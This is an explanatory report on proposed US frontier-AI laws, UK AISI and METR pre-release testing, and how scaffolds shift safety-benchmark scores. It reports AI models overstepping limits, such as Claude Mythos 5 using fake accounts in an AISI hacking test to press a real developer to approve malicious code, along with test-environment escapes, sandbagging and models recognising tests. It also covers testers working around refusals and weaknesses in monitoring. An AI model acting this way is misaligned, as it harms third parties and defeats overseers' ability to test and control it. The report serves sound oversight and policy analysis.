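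By December the coalition had largely got what it wanted on pre-emption, at least in the text of the bills. None of the three current proposals pre-empts stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

If state laws stay in force, a developer like Tarn, the fictional company, would have to satisfy California, New York and Illinois in addition to a federal regulator. From 2028 it would need Illinois's annual audit as well as any federal assessment. A single examination could perhaps serve both purposes, but the Illinois auditor checks whether Tarn followed its own framework, while a federal evaluator might check whether the model is safe.

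### What each bill would require

The proposals differ most in who runs the tests and what happens if nobody in government acts on the results.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage in December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
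| Rule on release | Allowed unless the government blocks the model | Forbidden until the government approves the model | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text (*The FRONTIER Act*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, although the revision may have changed some details. It counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by moving most of the training into later stages. Tarn's first model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would have become a frontier model only after another 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training, more than twice the original amount.

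The duties grew with the size of the company, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). All frontier developers had to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they deployed it. The report had to cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. "Very large" developers were also subject to independent verification.

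Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. If Tarn, with annual revenue of $600 million, broke one rule for 90 days, it could owe $90 million, or 15% of that revenue. California's maximum for the same violation is $1 million in total, unless a court counts each day separately.

**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at every company.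 His bill relies on private verification organisations for this work.

Hashim and colleagues consider **the SAFE AI Act** the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties.

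The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not begin work until September 2028.

### One model under the three bills

Suppose Tarn finishes training its larger model on 1 March, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to have its engineers use the model for coding from April and to release it to the public in June. The model helps with 30 of 200 nerve-agent requests. Suppose also that each bill is fully in force and Tarn is big enough for all of the bill's duties to apply.

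Under the FRONTIER Act, the engineers could start in April. If the revised bill keeps the July rule, Tarn would have to report any catastrophic risk from this internal use. A private verifier would then examine the model and find the 30 failures, but would have no federal limit to compare them with. A government official would have to decide that the model was too dangerous and move to block it. The June draft let a federal or state attorney general ask a court to stop the release after a verifier's warning, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explained. If nobody acted, Tarn could publish its report and release the model in June.

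Under the MONITOR Act, the test results might be the same, perhaps from the same verifier, but Tarn could not release the model until the regulator approved it. If the regulator failed to act because it was undecided, overworked or short of staff, the model would stay off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the same inaction would allow the release.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would already be at Tarn when training finished and would test the model in March, before the engineers got it. If the government's standard allowed no more than 10 failures in 200, Tarn would have to improve the model or its safeguards, probably before the engineers could use it and certainly before the June release. Under California's law, Tarn can raise its own limit to 40 instead, but doing so would not meet the government's standard.

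The order changes if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. An approval rule tied to release does not directly prevent escapes during testing like those of summer 2026. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed weak containment beforehand, though a model could also escape during their own tests. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would also fit such a case best, because the model did something to a third party that its developer had not intended. If a terrorist used Tarn's nerve-agent instructions, the harm would come from a person's deliberate act, and a court might not treat it as an action by the model.

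Liability could matter a good deal in all three bills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different federal blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm gives the other duties their consequences, provided that companies cannot escape it through a blanket "safe harbor", a legal shield against lawsuits. The institute also warns that this principle is easy to state but that turning it into a workable standard is the hardest part.

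### Private verifiers

The idea of licensing private auditors as independent verification organisations comes partly from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of reaching them, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation.

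Supporters prefer this to a larger CAISI for two main reasons. The first is speed. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a document on the June draft, describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them "won't work". The second reason is the lack of good tests. According to the Washington Examiner article, funding CAISI to run the tests would not help much because "the tests don't exist yet", and competing private firms might invent them sooner.

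A great deal would depend on the licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong article, lists what the Commerce Department would have had to settle under the July text:

- rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing who funds a verifier;
- minimum requirements for an assessment;
- the circumstances in which a verifier must correct its work or lose its licence;
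- what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be responsible for all this, a post the bill created in a single line among its definitions. If the office started late or with few staff, there might be no licensed verifiers when the duties began.

Competition could also weaken the tests, because a developer in a hurry may prefer a verifier that is fast, cheap and easily satisfied. Policy Gradients expects reputation to keep verifiers honest, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive, and the Commerce Department can take away the licence of one that does shoddy work.

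Suppose Tarn can choose between two licensed firms. One sends the model 200 requests and finishes in a week. The other spends two months fine-tuning the model, trying different scaffolds and looking for ways around its refusals. Both meet the minimum requirements, and Tarn has a June deadline. Tarn will probably choose the first firm unless it gains something from the longer assessment, such as lower insurance costs or protection in court.

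The threat of losing a licence helps only if the Commerce Department can tell that the quick assessment missed something. To find out, it would have to repeat some of the tests, so it would need its own skilled testers anyway. A law could also have the department assign verifiers, which would stop Tarn from choosing a lenient one but would remove much of the competition that supporters value.

### Government evaluators inside companies

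The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would not depend on Tarn for their next contract. They could also watch the work as it happened, so an evaluator who had been there since January might see an early version of the model fail 80 times, or see Tarn's staff drop a more effective way of asking the questions. A verifier who arrives in May and reads that a later version failed 30 times may never learn about either.

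There are few enough frontier developers for the government to test their models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would be 50 people, compared with the 38 on the EU's new enforcement team. Hiring them would be difficult because the companies want people with the same skills and can usually pay more.

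The institute also warns that a requirement for assessment before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Without enough staff and tools, CAISI would have to hold models back, skip tests or rely on the developers' own results. Relying on developers' results would be tempting because it would look much like a proper assessment to outsiders.

The government would probably have to rotate its staff to keep them independent, as with the embedded evaluators in California's AB 1, and each new evaluator would need time to learn how Tarn's systems worked. Political pressure is another weakness, because officials who answer to the Commerce Secretary may find it hard to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's is safe.

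Congress could use both CAISI and private verifiers. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, treats them as two of the strongest ways to vet models before release. A sensible combination would have private firms do the routine testing and CAISI repeat a random sample of it, along with every assessment of a model that seemed close to a dangerous threshold. Verifiers would have a reason to be thorough because they would not know which of their reports CAISI would check.

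### Orders to retrain a model or slow its development

The power to block a model would also let the regulator get it changed, because Tarn would probably fine-tune a blocked model, add a filter, or do both, and then ask for another test. The regulator would have to be more careful with an open-weight model, because other people could cheaply undo the refusals that fine-tuning had added.

The SAFE AI Act would allow a different kind of order, aimed at how the company develops AI. CAISI could make a developer set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature. They think CAISI could use it to ban fully automated AI research, in which models would develop better models with nobody checking the steps.

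Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on the growth of capabilities. If CAISI capped the computing power Tarn could use for automated research, inspectors could check its data-centre records. A limit on capability growth requires an agreed measure of capability, and Tarn might not know how much a training run had improved a model until the run was over. It could then break the limit by accident, or be tempted to test less thoroughly to make the improvement look smaller.

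Human oversight is also hard to specify. A developer could comply with a rule that a person must approve every experiment even if that person approved 500 a day without reading them. CAISI would have to ask what the person could see, how much time they had and how often they said no.

### Anthropic's draft

While members of Congress worked on their bills, Anthropic circulated its own confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

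Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the rest of the bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The bill would also pre-empt some state laws.

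The dispute was mostly about when the government could block a model. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

On Politico's account of the list, the 30 failures by Tarn's model would not give the government grounds to block it, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. Even if the requests had been about a virus, officials would have to show that the danger was imminent. Tests can rarely establish that somebody is about to use a model's help, even when they establish that the help is usable.

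Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. That seems possible, because a statute that listed the only permitted grounds for blocking a model could rule out improvised measures like the June order, in which the government probably used export-control powers to take Anthropic's models offline. People who thought that order arbitrary may welcome a strict test, but the draft could list more dangers and require less proof without giving officials unlimited discretion.

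Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. After safety advocates reacted angrily, the company said it would revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Delay

Compulsory testing delays the benefits of useful models. One supporter of the July bill, quoted by Obernolte's office, wanted people to build new technologies instead of navigating "unnecessary federal red tape". This objection is strongest against the MONITOR Act, because its approval requirement would delay every covered model, including harmless ones.

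Maloy replies that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Developers already test their models for weeks before release, so much of the federal assessment could run alongside that work. The present system can also delay launches, and with less warning, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A law with a fixed deadline might delay launches longer on average but make them easier to plan.

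Hashim and colleagues, who support regulation, call the 18 months before the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would start work "a very, very long wait", given how quickly AI is advancing. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June, so several generations of models could appear in that time. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but without evaluators inside the companies, the Commerce Secretary would depend on voluntary tests, whistleblowers and news reports to know when to use it.

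### Regulatory capture

Capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Jacobs complains that companies now "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. Hashim similarly thinks the Anthropic draft reads like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Large developers might also favour duties that they can afford but smaller competitors cannot.

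Government standards address the first complaint better than frameworks companies write for themselves. They don't remove the problem, since officials will need the companies' expertise to write them, and some officials will later want jobs in the industry. Publishing drafts and comments would at least let outsiders see who asked for what. Duties that increase with a company's size, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, reduce the danger for small competitors.

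Among the three bills, the risk of financial capture seems greatest where private verifiers do the testing, because they will have few possible clients. A ban on payments that depend on results does not help much if a verifier earns half its income from one developer, because that developer can hire another verifier the next year.

### Competition with China

Another supporter of the July bill said in the statement from Obernolte's office, "America must lead the world in artificial intelligence." People who hold this view worry that testing would delay American companies while Chinese ones moved ahead.

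China also requires security assessments and filings for AI, so an American approval rule would not be uniquely burdensome. But the Chinese rules do not require the long dangerous-capability evaluations that American evaluators would probably run.

A harder version of the objection is that blocking an American model does little if a foreign one with the same ability is already available, which was part of Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June. If the American model is well ahead, a block gives defenders time, perhaps a few months, to repair their systems. The bills would therefore do more good if they required the regulator to compare a model with what attackers could already get, and to say how it expected people to use the time gained.

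### Political misuse

A government that can block models can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, already sees this danger in the federal review. A statute would improve on that review if it made officials give reasons, set deadlines and let companies go to court. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and describe the bill's emergency power as "targeted" at serious and immediate danger.

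Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the Under Secretary in charge, so the office could hardly have resisted pressure from above. The bill also let state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the duties. Trahan's office defends this arrangement in its explanation of the June draft, saying that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". State enforcement protects against a federal government that ignores violations by its allies, but it offers much less protection to a company that the federal government wants to harm.

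Approval regimes are the easiest to misuse quietly. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could block Tarn's model by leaving the application unanswered and blaming a shortage of staff, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would have to take a step that Tarn could challenge. Congress could prevent this by counting an application as approved if the regulator had not answered within, say, 60 days, but then any model that the regulator had not examined in time would go on sale untested.

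## Outside testers without legal powers: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

The bills in Congress would let outside testers examine a model even without its developer's consent. Two of the best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the government, and METR, a non-profit research group in California. Today, both can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither can stop a release.

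### How AISI tests a model

The British government set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Its job is to test the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It receives £80 million a year in taxpayer funding.

A test starts with an agreement about what the developer will share. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of the classifiers that screen requests and answers, along with the scores those classifiers produced. The companies also shared how their safeguards work and what weaknesses they know of. Testers can use this material to look for ways around the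 safeguards.

AISI also tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI gave the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI had also deliberately left it connected to the internet, as was the institute's normal practice at the time.

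AISI ran the exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI published an incident report on 4 August 2026 and a further investigation in October, on the same day that Anthropic published its own. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested. If Anthropic alone had studied the runs, the public would have heard only one explanation.

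The test also caused some of the harm that testing is supposed to prevent. AISI no longer connects models to the internet by default in its cyber tests. A law that gave testers more dangerous versions of models would also need to set safety rules for the testers.

Another AISI result shows how quickly tests become too easy. Two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Once models can finish the hardest test, it reveals little about how much better the next model is, so AISI has to keep building harder tests.

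### What each level of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Suppose AISI wants to know whether the model made by Tarn, the fictional company, can help with nerve agents.

**The released product.** If Tarn shares nothing before launch, AISI can test the model only as a customer. Tarn's filters will block many of the 200 requests, so a good result might mean that the model knows little or only that the filters work. Usage limits can also keep the sample too small to be reliable. If AISI finds a danger, the public will already have access to the model.

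**Queries before release.** With "black-box" access, testers can send requests and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. They learn much more if Tarn also lets them switch off the filters and gives them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Suppose the normal version gives usable help with 30 of 200 requests and the helpful-only version with 150. The normal version is then refusing many requests it could help with, and somebody could find a way around those refusals. If both versions help with about 30, the model probably isn't able to help with many more. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help testers distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

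Testing a model by querying it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a request gets usable help once in 200 tries, on average. A tester who sends it 200 times has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of seeing no failure. A criminal who can send it thousands of times will almost certainly get usable help.

With "grey-box" access, testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which gives them a better idea of the most it could do for a determined attacker. They can also see the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to choose each word. Testers can use these to estimate how often a rare answer would appear without waiting for one.

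**"White-box" access** lets testers see and change the model's internal calculations. On open-weight models, this has exposed dangerous abilities that queries missed. It can also help detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

Testers also need information from the company, because even with deep access to a model they may not know where to look. If Tarn tells AISI which chemistry it removed from the training data, AISI can check whether the model still lacks that knowledge. If Tarn shares full transcripts of its own tests, AISI can see whether a low score reflects a real limit or too little effort. Companies sometimes share much less. OpenAI once only assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

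The paper combines these kinds of access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Topics left out of the training data, statements about internal tests, a list of safeguards | Small updates and low-risk models |
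| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Detailed description of internal test methods | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Internal calculations, full access to the filters | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of the training data | Very large jumps in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues defined the access levels to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. They interpret AL1 as the minimum a signatory must offer. The Code does treat at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most evaluations.

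Practice has often fallen short of that. AISI and another tester, Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, testers can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short deadline also makes everything else testers are given less useful, since they can't read hundreds of transcripts in four days.

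Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Long tests can delay a launch, and the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the public gets a different version from the one AISI examined. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's machines, or in the developer's offices with temporary accounts. The researchers think AL2 is already feasible.

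### The White House request of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has typically tested such models before their public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

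A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request formally only put AISI second in line to test the models, but the companies launched them without waiting, so AISI did not get to test them before launch.

AISI could presumably still test the public versions, as any customer could. But it lost the chance to warn the companies before launch, and without special access it could not test the models' abilities separately from their safeguards. Britain also had less time to prepare its defences.

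On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without running into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' account of the report, called this a softer stance on international safety work. The White House could make the same request again.

AISI had done nothing to cause the interruption, and the companies may not have wanted it either. AISI's access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government.

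### Britain's case against a testing law

Britain could try to secure this access by law. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, argued at the Doha Forum that independent testing before release should become normal for AI, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that she addressed developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai". Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes her reason: "Released models cannot be recalled". This applies especially to open-weight models, which she included.

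Metreweli also compared AISI's budget of £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That is about £25,000 of AI spending for every pound of AISI's budget.

The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing should not become a legal duty. He said the difficulty would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Most of these models come from the United States and China, and he thought no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), the Press Association's report, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

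British businesses rent most of their advanced AI from foreign companies, which might delay or skip a British launch to avoid the test. Officials also fear that a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience gives him some support, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed its Code of Practice, which requires outside evaluation in most cases. But Britain is a much smaller market, so companies would lose less by not selling there.

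September's events help both sides. They weaken Reynolds's argument because AISI lost early access without any British law to provoke it. But if Britain had already required AISI to test every frontier model before its sale, OpenAI would have had to choose between breaking British law, defying the White House and launching late in Britain. It would probably have launched late, which is the outcome Reynolds fears.

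His objection is therefore strongest against a rule that blocks sales until AISI has tested a model, and weaker against a duty to give AISI the developer's own test results, or a version of the model without safeguards, by the day of the British launch. Under that duty, AISI would get less warning, but the company would have little reason to delay the launch.

The government prefers an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has left open the possibility of British protections before the talks finish. An agreement that included the United States would remove the conflict between the two governments' demands, but it would need the consent of a US administration that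 has only recently let AISI back in.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR also tests models, but much of its recent work has been checking the arguments developers make about safety. Its October 2026 review covers one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). The report covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

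Anthropic's case has several layers:

- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would help them do harm unnoticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do serious harm.
- Severe misalignment that it has failed to notice is unlikely, given how it trained and tested the models.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

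In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no new testing. They call their review relatively lightweight. AISI would be doing something similar if it judged Tarn's model from Tarn's own account of the 200 requests.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they based this mainly on the first layer, the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

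The layers need different kinds of evidence. A model that can't plan and hide a complicated attack is fairly safe whatever its aims. A reviewer who relies on the model's training has to believe that it behaves as well in real use as it does in tests. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A reviewer who relies on monitoring has to know how much the monitors miss.

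The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders still can't see the examples, so they have to rely on METR's account of what they show.

Reassurance based on limited capability also goes out of date as models improve. METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same report, on AI that takes over research and development. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

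METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous report on automated research (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

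Preparing for an outside review can turn up problems before the reviewers start. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

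### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR's terms with Anthropic changed over a few months in 2026.

| Published | What METR examined | What it received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Research ability of Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview, 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
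| October | Argument about misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| November | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose. This avoids the main conflict of interest in commercial auditing, but a tester that charges nothing must fund its staff some other way. AISI is publicly funded, so it does not depend on the companies' money either.

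Anthropic chose to give METR access and can withdraw it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss.

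Personal ties are a further problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. In a field this small, such rules might leave few people who know how to run the tests.

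METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in October it severely criticised the misalignment report while Anthropic held a veto, which it did not use. METR has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

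But in all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports discussed here, METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. A company can more easily publish criticism of its reasoning than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. Outsiders have not seen how Anthropic would respond to such a finding, or whether METR would keep its access afterwards.

Giving outside testers more access has not always made more evidence public. In October, METR saw one internal document, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. In November, METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which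 important evidence was missing.

The right to disclose redactions is an improvement on a veto because readers know when they are relying on METR's judgement. Giving a regulator the unredacted review could improve on it further, by letting someone with legal powers check the reasoning while keeping commercial secrets out of public view. The White House accord does not guarantee this.

AISI's freedom to publish has a different weakness. No developer pays its staff, and it reported the Mythos 5 incident less than two months after Anthropic released the model. But AISI can lose its access at any time, and British ministers are anxious to keep American companies cooperating, so it has a reason to be careful about how it criticises them.

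## Experiments on whether test results hold in real use

AISI, METR and the developers mostly test a model in conditions they control. After release, customers put it inside software that adds tools, splits up tasks or changes how questions reach the model. Compulsory testing protects people only if the results still roughly hold in that software. Researchers have begun to check this and have found that scores can depend a good deal on how the tester asks the question.

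### The same models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured whether a scaffold changes a model's scores on common safety tests. The study used six models as they stood in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions:

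- 800 questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes;
- 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions;
- 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, of which it should refuse 125 and answer 375;
- 500 questions on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe.

Each model answered questions in four set-ups. In the first, it received only the question. In the second, called ReAct, it reasoned in steps and could use simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's draft. In the fourth, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them in separate calls, and combined the answers in a final call.

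This produced 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from the wrong version of Gemini.

| Set-up | Safe answers, all benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce led to about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

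Models differed widely around these averages. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes nearly cancel out in the table, so a regulator could not predict a scaffold's effect on a particular model from its average effect.

Part of the drop in scores came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the parts of a question rarely included the options. When Gringras restored them in a smaller test with five models, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The drop is therefore real for a company that runs its requests through such software, but it does not show that the models had become less willing to behave safely.

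### Multiple choice and free answers

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in two forms, once with options to choose from and once in their own words.

| What the questions test | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

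The format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, while Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic when models answered in their own words. If a law required a score of 95% for avoiding stereotypes, the models would on average fail in one format and pass in the other, so a developer free to choose the format could pick the one that gives higher scores.

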